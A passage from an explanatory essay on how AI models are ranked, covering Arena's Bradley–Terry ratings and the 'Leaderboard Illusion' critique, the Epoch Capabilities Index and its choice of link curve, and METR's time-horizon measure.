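The strong general factor is the best reply to the objection that the weights are arbitrary. When scores on many tests rise and fall together, reasonable changes to the weights leave most of the ranking intact. Artificial Analysis provides a partial test of this. Its *Capability Indexes Methodology* describes separate indexes for fields such as law and finance, each weighted by how often real work in that field calls for each capability. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 dominates new industry benchmarks at a steep premium*, Claude Fable 5 came first on all six indexes in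 July 2026, while models below the top tier changed places from one field to the next.

The reply has limits, though. A general factor depends partly on which models are sampled. The open models in Desai and colleagues' sample ranged from 0.5 billion to 685 billion parameters, and Hardy and colleagues found that the general factor closely follows size. With such a wide range of sizes, bigger models would do better at nearly everything. Among leading models of similar scale, the factor could be much weaker. Benchmarks also sample a narrow range of tasks, mostly English text in the case of the Intelligence Index, whereas Chilson and Schwitzgebel mean everything a mind might do. Their argument holds for intelligence in that broad sense, but an average can still be useful for a stated range of work.

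Without agreed weights, models can only be partially ordered, with one ranking above another only if it does at least as well on every test and better on at least one. Such a lead holds under any choice of positive weights and any increasing rescaling of the separate tests, but it is rare among the top models. When version 5 of the Intelligence Index appeared, for example, three models were each best on at least one test, so none of them ranked above another in the partial order. Claude Opus 5.5 led overall with 58 and was best on FrontierCode, HLE-Diamond and AA-Omniscience. GPT-6 Astra was best on Terminal-Bench-Science and the hard CritPt problems. Kimi K3.1 Pro was best on Terminal-Bench, although it was 12 points behind Opus 5.5 overall.

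An index could take a middle course between a full ranking and this very cautious one by publishing the range of weights over which each lead holds. For models A and B from the earlier example, it would report that B leads on the plain mean and keeps that lead as long as benchmark 1 has less than 52% of the weight.

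## Ratings from head-to-head votes

Arena, a public website for comparing AI models, leaves the choice of tests and weights to its visitors, whereas an index needs someone to choose them. The founding paper, *Chatbot Arena* (2024), describes how a visitor types any request, two unnamed models answer, and the visitor votes for the better answer before learning the models' names. The site began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a research project at UC Berkeley, later became the company LMArena, and took its present name in January 2026. By 21 August 2026, its text leaderboard covered 394 models and more than 7.9 million votes, according to Mehr News' *رتبه بندی مدلهای هوش مصنوعی* (2026).

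In the last week of November, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led that leaderboard with a rating of 1527, and Claude Opus 4.7 was tenth with 1501, according to ITHome's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026). The 26-point gap implies that voters would prefer the first model to the tenth about 54% of the time.

### From votes to ratings

A plain win rate would flatter a model that mostly met weak opponents. The Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, allows for the strength of the opposition. It gives each model i a positive strength π(i) and assumes that

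P(i beats j) = π(i) / (π(i) + π(j)).

The odds that model i beats model j are π(i)/π(j), the ratio of their strengths. A model of strength 3 beats one of strength 2 in 60% of votes, or odds of 1.5 to 1. The Rasch model uses the same formula, with a question's difficulty in place of the opponent's strength.

Elo ratings, which come from chess, put strengths on a logarithmic scale. A model with strength π has a rating of 400 × log₁₀ π plus a constant, so a model rated d points above another has odds of 10^(d/400) to 1 of beating it.

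| Rating gap | Odds of winning a vote | Share of votes won, leaving out ties |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 100 | 1.78 to 1 | 64% |
| 200 | 3.16 to 1 | 76% |
| 400 | 10 to 1 | 91% |

The arena at first updated its ratings after each vote, as chess officials do after each game. In December 2023 it switched to fitting all the votes together. *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models* (Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil, 2024) explains that ratings updated after each vote adapt when voting patterns change but never settle. Fitting all the votes together lets the ratings settle but removes that ability to adapt.

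### A balance within a pool

The fit is a logistic regression, which finds the ratings that make the recorded votes most probable. *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena* (Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang) gives the formula for how the log-probability of a vote's result changes with the logarithm of a model's strength. The rate of change is y − p, where y is 1 if the model wins and 0 if it loses, and p is its predicted chance of winning. At the best fit, these rates sum to zero over each model's votes, so its actual number of wins (the sum of y) equals its expected number (the sum of p).

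Suppose each pair among models A, B and C gets 100 votes. A beats both B and C by 60 to 40, and B and C split 50–50, so A has 120 wins and the others have 90 each. If B and C each have a strength of 2, a strength of 4 for A would predict 133 wins for A, and a strength of 2 would predict 100. Only a strength of 3 predicts 120. A's rating is therefore the strength at which its predicted wins equal its actual wins, and it depends on the particular pool of opponents, voters and prompts.

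Only differences between ratings affect the predictions, so the zero point is a convention, and adding 500 points to every model's rating would change nothing. If a site with ten models kept its average rating at 1000 and then added ten models that were on average 200 points weaker, each of the original ten would gain 100 points without improving. A rating of 1500 may therefore indicate different levels of performance in different years.

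The gap between two models is more stable. If the Bradley–Terry model holds exactly, the gap doesn't depend on which other models are in the pool or how often each pair is compared, although more votes make the estimate more precise. But the gap still depends on what people ask. Suppose model X can solve hard problems that Y can't, and voters are otherwise indifferent between them. If 10% of prompts are hard, X wins all of those and half of the rest, 55% in total, and leads by 35 points. If 20% are hard, X wins 60% and leads by 70 points.

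The gap between two models' ratings can change over time. ITHome's *Arena 公布新一轮 AI 大模型周榜* (2026) lists Claude Opus 5.5 at 1813 and GPT-6 Astra at 1786 for web development in early October. This 27-point gap had grown to 56 points by late November. The 29-point increase is larger than the combined margin of error of roughly 23 points, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. New opponents, new voters and new prompts could all have contributed.

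### Odds of winning and amounts of capability

Multiplying every strength by the same number leaves all the odds unchanged. Strengths therefore form a ratio scale of winning odds, provided that the odds multiply as the model requires. For example, if A beats B at 2 to 1 and B beats C at 3 to 1, A must beat C at 6 to 1.

Votes meet this condition only roughly. Chen, Chiang and colleagues sorted arena answers by tone in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* Very positive answers beat positive ones 55% of the time, and positive answers beat very negative ones 60% of the time. Multiplying the odds gives an expected win rate of 64% for very positive answers over very negative ones, but the actual rate was only 57%. Very negative answers are probably rare, so chance may account for some of the shortfall.

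*Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) provides better evidence from an analysis of 1.8 million arena votes. When two models are nearly identical, voters compare them on the few details that differ, which makes the result more one-sided than the ratings imply. Votes between versions of one model were 1.37 times as decisive as Bradley–Terry predicts. The factor was 1.26 for different sizes of one generation and 1.12 for models from the same lab. If the factor multiplies the rating gap, a new version that leads its predecessor by 50 points would win about 60% of the votes between them instead of 57%. Correcting for similarity hardly changed the order of the leaderboard, so the order is safer to rely on than the odds implied by the ratings, especially when a developer compares a new model with its old one.

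Even perfectly consistent odds would not measure how much more capable one model is than another. A 120-point lead means twice the odds of winning a vote, but those odds depend on how reliably voters notice and care about a difference, which isn't the same as how large the difference is. A model whose answers were always slightly clearer would have infinite odds if every voter noticed, while a model far better at research mathematics might have even odds if visitors asked only for recipes. Claude Fable 5.2 leads Muse Wonder by 21 points on the Intelligence Index, but it trailed 1502 to 1512 in the text arena in late November. It was also level there with the older Claude Opus 4.6, at 1503. Fable 5.2 came first on the web development leaderboard, where visitors judge working pages.

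### When preferences form a cycle

The Bradley–Terry model puts all models in a single order, but voters' preferences can form a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Here are the votes from the earlier example beside a second set that contains such a cycle.

| | No cycle | Cycle |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 60–40 | 75–25 |
| B against C | 50–50 | 65–35 |
| A against C | 60–40 | 45–55 |
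| Total wins for A, B and C | 120, 90, 90 | 120, 90, 90 |

Every model has the same number of wins in both columns, so the fit gives the same ratings, with A 70 points above B and C. The leaderboard would not show that C beats A in the second case. If B left the pool in that case, only the votes between A and C would remain, and C would lead by 35 points. The order of two models can therefore depend on a third, as it can in rankings by mean win rate.

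The clearest evidence of real cycles comes from AI judges, language models that choose the better of two answers in place of a person. *ELSPR* (2025) reports that recent studies found significant intransitivity even with GPT-4 as the judge, and that rewording the judge's instructions in six ways helped little. Many such tests compare every model with one fixed baseline. In the cyclic votes above, A would score 75% and C 35% against B as the baseline, although C beats A. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) proposes using tournaments instead. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) represents each answer by several numbers instead of one, which lets a statistical model reproduce cycles.

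Cycles in human votes are harder to establish. Chen and colleagues found no cycle among the five tones they compared, but that result may not hold for models. The arena's 394 models make 77,421 pairs, so its 7.9 million votes average only about 100 per pair. With 100 votes, a win rate has a standard error of 5 percentage points, which is too large to reveal a cycle in which each model beats the next 52% of the time.

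### The Leaderboard Illusion

A fair rating also requires votes that fairly sample what a model can do. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined 2 million votes on 243 models and argued in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that the arena had broken this condition. Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard.

"The Leaderboard Illusion" mainly criticized private testing on Chatbot Arena. Developers could enter several unnamed variants of a model, see the scores and publish only the best. Meta had 27 such variants in the arena shortly before it released Llama 4. Every score contains some luck, so the best of several scores is too high on average. To demonstrate the effect, the researchers entered two identical copies of one model, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Two different variants of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with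 nine models between them.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* correctly replied that the identical copies had overlapping margins of error. It also disputed the size of the gain, which Singh and colleagues' simulations estimated at about 100 points for 10 variants in one passage and about 50 points for 20 variants in another. LMArena objected that these figures depended on an arbitrary choice of how much the variants differed. It estimated the gain from luck at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said the gain would shrink to zero as new votes arrived.

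A rough calculation supports LMArena's position on how much luck can inflate a rating. After 3,000 votes against equally strong opponents, a rating has a standard error of about 6 points, so the highest-rated of 50 identical variants would on average be rated about 14 points too high. New votes would correct that error, but they would not remove the lead of a variant chosen because arena voters actually prefer it, and that lead may reflect how pleasing its answers are more than how capable it is. Something close to this happened with Llama 4, when Meta entered a version customised to please voters. LMArena said in a statement, quoted by Willison (2025), that Meta should have made the customisation clearer.

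The study's other criticism was unequal access. On their busiest days, a Google model and an OpenAI model each took part in 34% of battles, while the highest rate for the start-up Reka was 3.3%. Google and OpenAI received an estimated 19.2% and 20.4% of the arena's data, compared with a combined 29.7% for 83 open-weight models. LMArena said it showed the best models more often to give visitors a better experience.

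More votes mainly make a rating more precise, but the prompts collected with them are also useful for training. Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small model on different mixtures of data. The copy trained without arena data won 23.5% of comparisons with Llama 3.1 8B on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 prompts from the arena. The copy trained on 70% arena data won 49.9%, but scored slightly lower on MMLU, a general knowledge test. LMArena pointed out that an AI judge scores Arena-Hard, so the experiment doesn't show that human votes would rise as much. The experiment is still good evidence that training can fit a model to the arena's prompts without improving it elsewhere.

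Singh and colleagues also found that the arena had stopped showing 205 of the 243 models, although it officially listed only 47 as retired. This matters because the mix of prompts changes over time, and a retired model's rating reflects only the prompts from before its removal. Between April 2023 and January 2025, the share of prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9% to 43.5%. When the team simulated four models, removing one midway through such a shift changed the order of the other three.

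### Correcting for length and style

Voters like long, well-formatted answers, which can lift a model's rating even if the content is no better. In August 2024 Li and colleagues added style to the regression. The log-odds of a win became the difference in the models' strengths plus terms for differences in length, headings, bold text and lists. They divided the difference in length by the combined length, so a gap of 20 tokens (word fragments) counts for much more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens than between answers of 500 and 520.

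After the correction, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most leading models of the time, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose to tie for first place on hard prompts. Length had by far the largest effect. When Chen and colleagues also corrected for emoji and tone in April 2025, the coefficient for length was still more than five times the size of any other. With this further correction, Grok-3 and Meta's experimental Llama 4 model dropped, while Claude 3.7, which has a more neutral style, rose.

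Unlike an uncorrected rating, a corrected rating estimates how often voters would prefer a model if both answers had the same style. The data can't fully determine this, because nobody assigned the styles at random. As Li and colleagues acknowledge, an answer may be long because it explains its reasoning, and the regression would then treat part of its quality as style. The effect of style on votes also varies by task. In August 2025 the arena turned the correction off by default for its search leaderboard, where style seemed to influence voters differently.

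### The arena in 2026

Arena still lets developers test several variants privately and withdraw them, according to its *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*. Singh and colleagues had asked for a published limit on the number of private variants, such as three at a time, and for the release of every score. Arena instead marks a model's score as preliminary until enough votes arrive after the model's public release. It has met other demands more fully by publishing a list of retired models and giving public models a roughly equal chance of selection.

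Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records that since July 2025 the regression has given more weight to battles involving rarely shown models. This represents models more equally but widens the margins of error. Since May 2026 the leaderboards have also counted votes from ordinary one-model chats that the site turns into battles partway through. Voters in these chats favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the one they had been talking to, so the regression now corrects for both biases.

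Arena also publishes a range of possible ranks for each model. A model's best possible rank is one plus the number of models whose lower bounds are above its upper bound. In late November, Fable 5.2 was eighth in the text arena with a rating of 1502 ± 8, which gives an upper bound of 1510. Only the top two models had lower bounds above that, so Fable 5.2 could have been as high as third.

The site's Agent Arena, launched in June 2026, scores agents, which carry out tasks over many steps, using people's behaviour as well as their votes. For example, it tracks whether people download the files or ask for a retry. The scores are percentages, not Elo ratings, so a model's agent score can't be subtracted from its text rating.

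## The Epoch Capabilities Index: one scale from many benchmarks

Voters can compare any two models that are in the arena at the same time, but models from different years often have no benchmark in common. According to Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI*, benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, meaning the best models all score too close to 100% to tell apart. Testers then turn to harder benchmarks, on which most older models would score near zero.

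Percentages from different benchmarks can't be compared directly. GPT-5 mini scored 78% on OTIS Mock AIME, a set of competition mathematics problems, and 19% on the much harder FrontierMath. A reader who didn't know that both scores came from the same model could easily think one came from a strong model and the other from a weak one.

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) to put models tested on different benchmarks on a single scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes the method behind the index, which connects benchmarks through models tested on more than one of them.

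### Linking two tests

Suppose model P scores 50% on an old benchmark and model R scores 50% on a new one. A third model, Q, scores 88% on the old benchmark and 27% on the new one. In log-odds, 88% is about 2, 50% is 0 and 27% is about −1. If log-odds equal ability minus difficulty, as in the Rasch model, Q's ability is about 2 units above the old benchmark's difficulty and 1 unit below the new one's, so the new benchmark is about 3 units harder. A score of 50% means that a model's ability equals the benchmark's difficulty, so R is about 3 units ahead of P, although the two were never tested on the same benchmark.

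Educational testers call this test linking. With dozens of benchmarks and many models like Q, the links never agree exactly, so a statistical fit is needed to reconcile them as closely as possible.

### The formula and the fit

Ho and colleagues fitted this formula:

score(m, b) = σ(α(b) × (C(m) − D(b)))

- score(m, b) is the share of benchmark b that model m gets right.
- C(m) is the model's capability.
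- D(b) is the benchmark's difficulty, the capability at which the predicted score is 50%.
- α(b) is the benchmark's slope, which sets how steeply scores rise with capability.
- σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1.

This is item response theory applied to whole benchmarks instead of single questions, and the slope is what that theory calls discrimination. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, with ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles. Both have a difficulty of 145.4 on the index, but their slopes differ.

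| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Predicted score at ECI 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Predicted score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | About 35 | About 13 |

ARC-AGI separates models near its own difficulty more sharply, while WeirdML remains informative over a wider range.

For their 2025 paper, Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They left out any model with results on three benchmarks or fewer, but the scores still cover less than a fifth of the 6,802 possible pairs of model and benchmark. They fitted the capabilities, difficulties and slopes by minimizing the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, with a mild penalty on extreme values.

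The zero of such a scale is a convention, as it is for arena ratings. So is the unit, because doubling all capabilities and difficulties while halving all slopes leaves every predicted score the same. Ho and colleagues set both by fixing WinoGrande, a benchmark of common-sense questions, at difficulty 0 and slope 1. On the resulting scale, GPT-4 scored 1.60, o1-mini 2.16 and GPT-5 2.65.

If the formula is right, the capabilities therefore lie on an interval scale. The ratio of GPT-5's value to GPT-4's is meaningless, but o1-mini is about halfway between the two whichever zero point and unit are chosen.

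### How well the formula predicts scores

R², the share of the variation in scores that the predictions account for, averaged 0.71 for benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 0.81 for those with more than 40. The typical error across all benchmarks was about 10 percentage points. The fit is good for a formula with one number per model, but this error is often larger than the gap between rival models.

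Some of the errors follow a pattern. On SWE-bench Verified, which asks models to fix bugs in real software, the formula predicted too high a score for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and too low a score for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. On GeoBench, which requires models to interpret images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. Ho and colleagues call this weak evidence that Anthropic optimises its models more for code and Google more for image tasks.

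The pattern breaks measurement invariance, since two models with the same estimated capability get different expected scores depending on who made them. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that no single number can fully describe what a model can do, and say they chose one for simplicity. A single number is even less adequate when the comparison includes humans. *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* uses four skill axes because most humans score nearly perfectly on ARC-AGI and close to chance on hard science questions, while many models show the opposite.

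Developers might also train for the benchmarks they report. To check, Ho and colleagues estimated capabilities twice, once from benchmarks that major developers had reported and once from benchmarks that none of them had. The estimates from the reported benchmarks were 0.12 units higher on average, about a fifth of the yearly gain at the frontier. Random splits of the benchmarks often produced differences as large, so the difference isn't clear evidence of such training. With only about ten benchmarks in each group, the test could have missed a moderate effect.

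### One benchmark, one vote

The fit treats each benchmark as a single item, whatever its size. MMLU, a test of general knowledge, has about 16,000 questions, but the calculation uses only a model's overall percentage, just as it does for a benchmark with a hundred questions.

Ho and colleagues admit that splitting a benchmark into two halves of similar difficulty would roughly double its weight in the fit, even though every answer stayed the same. For example, suppose a model scores 50% and 73% on two benchmarks, each with difficulty 0 and slope 1. The best-fitting capability is about 0.47. If the second benchmark is split in two and the model scores 73% on each half, the estimate rises to 0.63.

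Ordinary item response theory avoids this by using answers to individual questions, which belong to the same pool however people group them. Ho and colleagues wanted to include as wide a range of tests as possible, and many benchmarks don't publish individual answers, so they used whole-benchmark scores. The index therefore still involves a choice of weights, though less openly than an average does, and those weights depend partly on how benchmark makers grouped their questions.

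### The index in late 2026

Epoch now sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, much as Celsius sets the freezing and boiling points of water at 0 and 100. These two models replaced WinoGrande as the anchor. At launch, the upper anchor was GPT-5 at its medium reasoning setting, according to *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*.

In autumn 2026 Epoch also replaced the least-squares fit with a Bayesian one, which gives a range of plausible values for every capability, difficulty and slope. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) gives two reasons for the change, better-justified uncertainty and direct comparisons between models. Epoch publishes the mean of each model's range as its score, with an interval that has a 90% probability of containing the true value. The two anchor models have no interval because they define the scale.

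The new version estimates how noisy each benchmark is and assumes that the noise shrinks near 0% and 100%. If scores on a benchmark scatter by 10 percentage points around a prediction of 50%, they scatter by 6 points around a prediction of 90%. *A benchmark is a sensor* explains that slope, difficulty and noise together determine how precisely a benchmark can place a model. With noise of 10 points, a single score near 50% would place a model with a standard error of about 2 ECI points on ARC-AGI and about 5 on WeirdML. For a model that scores 95% on ARC-AGI, the error would be more than 4 points, because even a large gain in capability would hardly raise its score.

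*The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reported a record score of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2 in November, ahead of GPT-6 Astra at 169. Astra's score was 166 in Lee's earlier analysis, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. A score can change like this, even if nobody has retested the model, because Epoch refits the whole index as results arrive. The switch to the Bayesian method changed the scores of models stronger than GPT-4 by only about one point on average.

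Bogaart and colleagues also give Astra a 72% probability of being more capable than Claude Opus 5.5 and a 99% probability of being more capable than Claude Fable 5.1. Both probabilities are valid only if capability is one number and the formula is correct. In Lee's analysis, Fable 5.1 scored higher than Astra on software engineering, 167 to 164. The formula treats such specialisation as random noise in each benchmark. But if a model is unusually good at code, its scores on several coding benchmarks will all be higher than the formula predicts, so the errors aren't independent and the 99% is probably too high.

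Lee's figures come from separate indexes for particular fields. Astra's score of 170 in mathematics means, as Epoch AI explains, that it did as well on mathematics benchmarks as one would expect from a model with a general score of 170. Because the score depends on how other models usually perform across fields, it doesn't show that Astra is better at mathematics than at software.

### What equal slopes would provide

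If every benchmark had the same slope, the formula would be the Rasch model, in which a given gap in ability produces the same gap in log-odds of success on every question. Suppose model X is one unit above model Y. On a question at Y's level, Y succeeds 50% of the time and X 73%. On a question two units harder, Y succeeds 12% of the time and X 27%. X's odds of success are 2.7 times Y's on both questions, as they would be on any other.

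This gives the Rasch model two unusual properties. The first, specific objectivity, means that the comparison between X and Y doesn't depend on which questions they answer. The second, sufficiency, means that an AI model's number of correct answers contains all the information about its ability, so it doesn't matter which questions it got right. *Conclusion*, the last chapter of Stanford AIMS Lab's textbook, describes these properties as the justification for using total scores as measurements. More flexible statistical models lose these properties but describe the data better. The two-parameter model adds a discrimination parameter for each question, and the three-parameter model also adds a chance of guessing correctly.

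The index uses a two-parameter model. A gain of 10 ECI points multiplies the ratio of right to wrong answers by about 2.2 on WeirdML and by about 8.2 on ARC-AGI. The odds ratio between two AI models therefore depends on the benchmark.

Even the order of difficulty of two benchmarks can change with a model's capability. A model at ECI 140 does worse on ARC-AGI than on WeirdML, but a model at 150 does better on ARC-AGI. This violates the independence condition of additive conjoint measurement, so Brogden's argument that the Rasch model gives an interval scale doesn't apply to the index.

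If Epoch restricted the index to benchmarks with nearly equal slopes, it would have to discard much of its already sparse data and might lose the links between old and new models. The index would then be a sound scale for the log-odds of answering benchmark questions correctly but, like arena ratings, not necessarily for capability.

### The curve sets the distances

The index uses the logistic function to convert percentages into distances, and other functions would give different distances. Statisticians call the assumed curve a link function. Suppose three models score 27%, 50% and 88% on a benchmark with slope 1. Under the logistic curve, these scores correspond to abilities of −0.99, 0 and 1.99 relative to the benchmark's difficulty. The step from 27% to 88% is 2.99 units, about three times the step from 27% to 50%.

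A common alternative is the normal curve, the running total of the bell curve. It puts the three models at −0.61, 0 and 1.17, which makes the long step about 1.9 times the short one. The complementary log-log curve, 1 − exp(−exp(x)), leaves 0% slowly and approaches 100% quickly. It puts the models at −1.16, −0.37 and 0.75, which makes the long step about 1.4 times the short one.

The table adds the mirror image of that curve, which rises quickly from 0% and approaches 100% slowly, and a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%. It also adds a step near the top of the scale, and it gives the size of every step as a multiple of the step from 27% to 50%.

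| Link function | 27% to 88% | 88% to 95% |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 3.0 | 0.96 |
| Normal | 2.9 | 0.77 |
| Complementary log-log | 2.4 | 0.44 |
| Its mirror image (log-log) | 3.7 | 1.4 |
| Straight line with cut-offs | 2.7 | 0.30 |

The logistic and normal curves nearly agree in the middle and diverge towards the ends, where many of the most interesting results lie. A model that improves from 88% to 95% gains almost as much under the logistic curve as one that improves from 27% to 50%, but less than a third as much under the straight line.

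The existing data don't show which curve is right, though better data might. Ho and colleagues tried the straight line with cut-offs in place of the logistic curve, and it fitted about equally well, with an R² of 0.868 against 0.864. The distances between models on the index therefore depend partly on the choice of curve. The same is true of IQ, to which Epoch compares the index. Makers of traditional IQ tests rank people by total score and then space the ranks to match a bell curve, so the distance between 115 and 130 is a product of the method.

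When models haven't taken the same test, the choice of curve can even change their order. Model Q scored 88% on the old benchmark and 27% on the new one. Suppose model S took only the old benchmark and scored 95%, while R again took only the new one and scored 50%. S leads Q by the step from 88% to 95%, and R leads Q by the step from 27% to 50%. In the table, R is narrowly ahead of S under the logistic curve and far ahead under the straight line, but S is ahead under the log-log curve. Only Q took both tests, so the scores aren't enough to determine whether S or R is better. More models that took both would narrow the range of curves that fit.

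### Keeping only the order

In 1971 the Dutch political scientist Robert Mokken published a method now called Mokken scaling, which requires all questions to reflect one trait. Each question can have its own curve, of any shape, as long as the chance of success never falls as the trait increases. If the curves also never cross, the questions have the same order of difficulty for everyone. The curves for WeirdML and ARC-AGI would never fall, but they would cross.

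Analysts check the fit by counting reversals, cases where a model fails an easy question but passes a hard one. Suppose 80 out of 100 models pass an easy question and 40 pass a hard one. If the results were unrelated, about 8 models would fail the easy question and pass the hard one. If 2 do, the scalability coefficient is 1 − 2/8 = 0.75. A coefficient of 1 means there were no reversals, and 0 means the results are unrelated. A very low value may indicate a faulty question. Stanford AIMS Lab reports that when researchers used this coefficient and similar statistics to flag benchmark questions, up to 84% of the flagged questions had errors, such as wrong answer keys.

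If each benchmark's curve can take any rising shape, the scale becomes ordinal. Suppose somebody replaced every capability on the index with its square. The models would stay in the same order, and every predicted score would stay the same if the curves were redrawn to match. No set of benchmark scores could therefore show that the original numbers were better than the squares. Fable 5.2 could still rank above Astra on such a scale, but the size of its lead would be meaningless.

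Mokken scaling would also work poorly with the gaps in Epoch's data, because it ranks test-takers by their total scores, which works only if they answered the same questions. The order of scores on each test is enough to place R above P in the first example, since R beat Q on one test and Q beat P on the other. But it isn't enough to rank R and S, which each beat Q on a different test. The logistic curve lets the index rank every pair of models, but the ranking of pairs like R and S depends on the curve.

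### Epoch's case for a linear scale

Epoch AI's *FAQ* describes the scale as linear: in theory, a 10-point gain should be equally "impressive" whether a model goes from 100 to 110 or from 140 to 150. This is true by construction within the formula, since either gain multiplies the odds on ARC-AGI by 8.2. But the first gain would raise the predicted score on that benchmark from 0.007% to 0.06%, a change too small to detect, while the second would raise it from 25% to 72%. Older, easier benchmarks measure progress at the lower level, so whether the two gains are equal depends on the links between benchmarks as well as on the formula's curve.

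The best evidence for Epoch's reading is Ho and colleagues' finding that estimated capability rises roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model. The capability estimates used no information about compute, so this relationship wasn't built in. Simple laws like this one eventually helped give physicists confidence in their temperature scales.

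However, more than one scale gives a simple law. If capability C on the index rises linearly with the logarithm of compute, then e^C rises as a fixed power of compute, which is just as simple. Each tenfold increase in compute adds the same amount to C but multiplies e^C by the same factor, so the steps in e^C get larger. Both scales rank the models identically. AI researchers have no theory of capability that favours either scale, whereas physicists had a theory of heat that favoured one temperature scale.

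Epoch warns that other quantities may not be linear in ECI points. At the index's launch, for example, 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of the length of tasks that models could complete. But Epoch treats a steeper trend on the index as a sign of faster progress, which requires a point to represent the same amount of progress everywhere on the scale. If the curve or the links stretch one part of the scale, steady progress will look like acceleration there. This is one reason researchers dispute the acceleration that the index shows in 2024.

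### Vertical scaling in schools

Schools that want to measure how much pupils learn from year to year have a similar problem. Ten-year-olds and fourteen-year-olds can't usefully take the same mathematics test. Test makers include some shared questions in the tests for neighbouring years and use them to put all the results on one scale, which is called vertical scaling.

The joined scales are much better at ranking pupils than at measuring growth. Depending on the statistical method, the same answers can show learning speeding up or slowing down with age, and the gap between strong and weak pupils widening or narrowing. A scale that starts with arithmetic and ends with algebra also may not measure one ability throughout. Similarly, what an AI index measures may gradually change if its newer benchmarks lean towards coding and long reasoning.

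Epoch's 2025 fit had much less data than a school test, which may have hundreds of questions and thousands of pupils. It covered 38 benchmarks and 179 models, and most model-benchmark pairs had no score. The difficulty estimates are least certain for the newest benchmarks. Few models do well on these at first, so Ho and colleagues think the fit probably overestimates their difficulty.

Benchmark makers also design new tests to separate current models. If real progress slowed but each new benchmark packed its tasks into a narrower range of difficulty, models would still climb from near 0% to near 100% in about the same time. The slope parameter can correct for this, because such a benchmark would show a steep slope when tested on models whose differences in capability are already known. But the correction works only if enough models take both old and new benchmarks, and if every benchmark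 follows the same curve apart from its position and steepness.

Unlike schools, which can't give a fourteen-year-old a new test as a ten-year-old, AI testers can run an old model on any new benchmark as long as somebody keeps a copy of the model. Filling in more of the missing scores this way would strengthen the links, though testers would still have to choose a curve.

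## METR's time horizon: capability measured in human working time

METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California, measures models in a familiar unit, the time a skilled person needs to do a task, whereas a point on the Epoch Capabilities Index has no meaning outside the index. A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours has an even chance of completing a software task that takes such a person two hours. According to Nguyen and Fithian's *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), METR's chart of these horizons helped build support for slowing AI development, including from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the US senator Bernie Sanders.

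### How METR calculates a horizon

METR first times professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, who have about five years of experience on average and are paid to complete each task as fast as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, so if one person takes one hour and another takes four, the length is two hours. METR usually collects about four attempts per task. But 29% of the 228 tasks in version 1.1 of its suite had no usable timings, so METR relied on experts' estimates instead.

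The model then attempts every task six times, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. A program marks each attempt, and reviewers check suspicious ones for cheating. METR fits this curve to the results:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = a − b × log₂(t)

Here p is the chance of success and t is the time the task takes a human, in minutes. The value of a reflects the model's strength, and b sets how fast its odds of success fall as tasks get longer. When p is 50%, the left side is zero, so log₂(t) = a/b and the horizon is 2^(a/b) minutes.

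GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%, according to a post by tdo (2025) in *tdko's Shortform*. These figures imply that b is about 0.56, so each doubling of task length multiplies GPT-5's odds of success by about 0.57. On this curve, GPT-5 completes 64% of tasks half as long as its 50% horizon and 36% of tasks twice as long as that horizon.

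The horizon is the task length, measured in human working time, at which a model is as likely to succeed as to fail. It isn't the time a model spends working, since AI agents typically finish several times faster than people when they succeed. METR counts 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, not as a 1,000-hour task, because many people could work on them in parallel.

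A 50% success rate on two-hour tasks is an average, and a model's chance of success on any one task can be much higher or lower. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

Because METR fits a separate value of b for each model, a model can do better on the tasks and get a lower horizon. For example, Claude Opus 4.6 failed a few very short tasks, and changing those failures to passes in the data lowers its horizon by about a quarter. The failures flatten the fitted curve. Without them, the curve drops more steeply and reaches 50% at a shorter task length.

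### A constant chance of failure

In 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple explanation for why success falls with task length. Suppose an agent has the same chance of a fatal mistake in every minute of a task, counted in human time. Its success rate then decays like a radioactive substance, with the 50% horizon h as the half-life:

p = 2^(−t/h)

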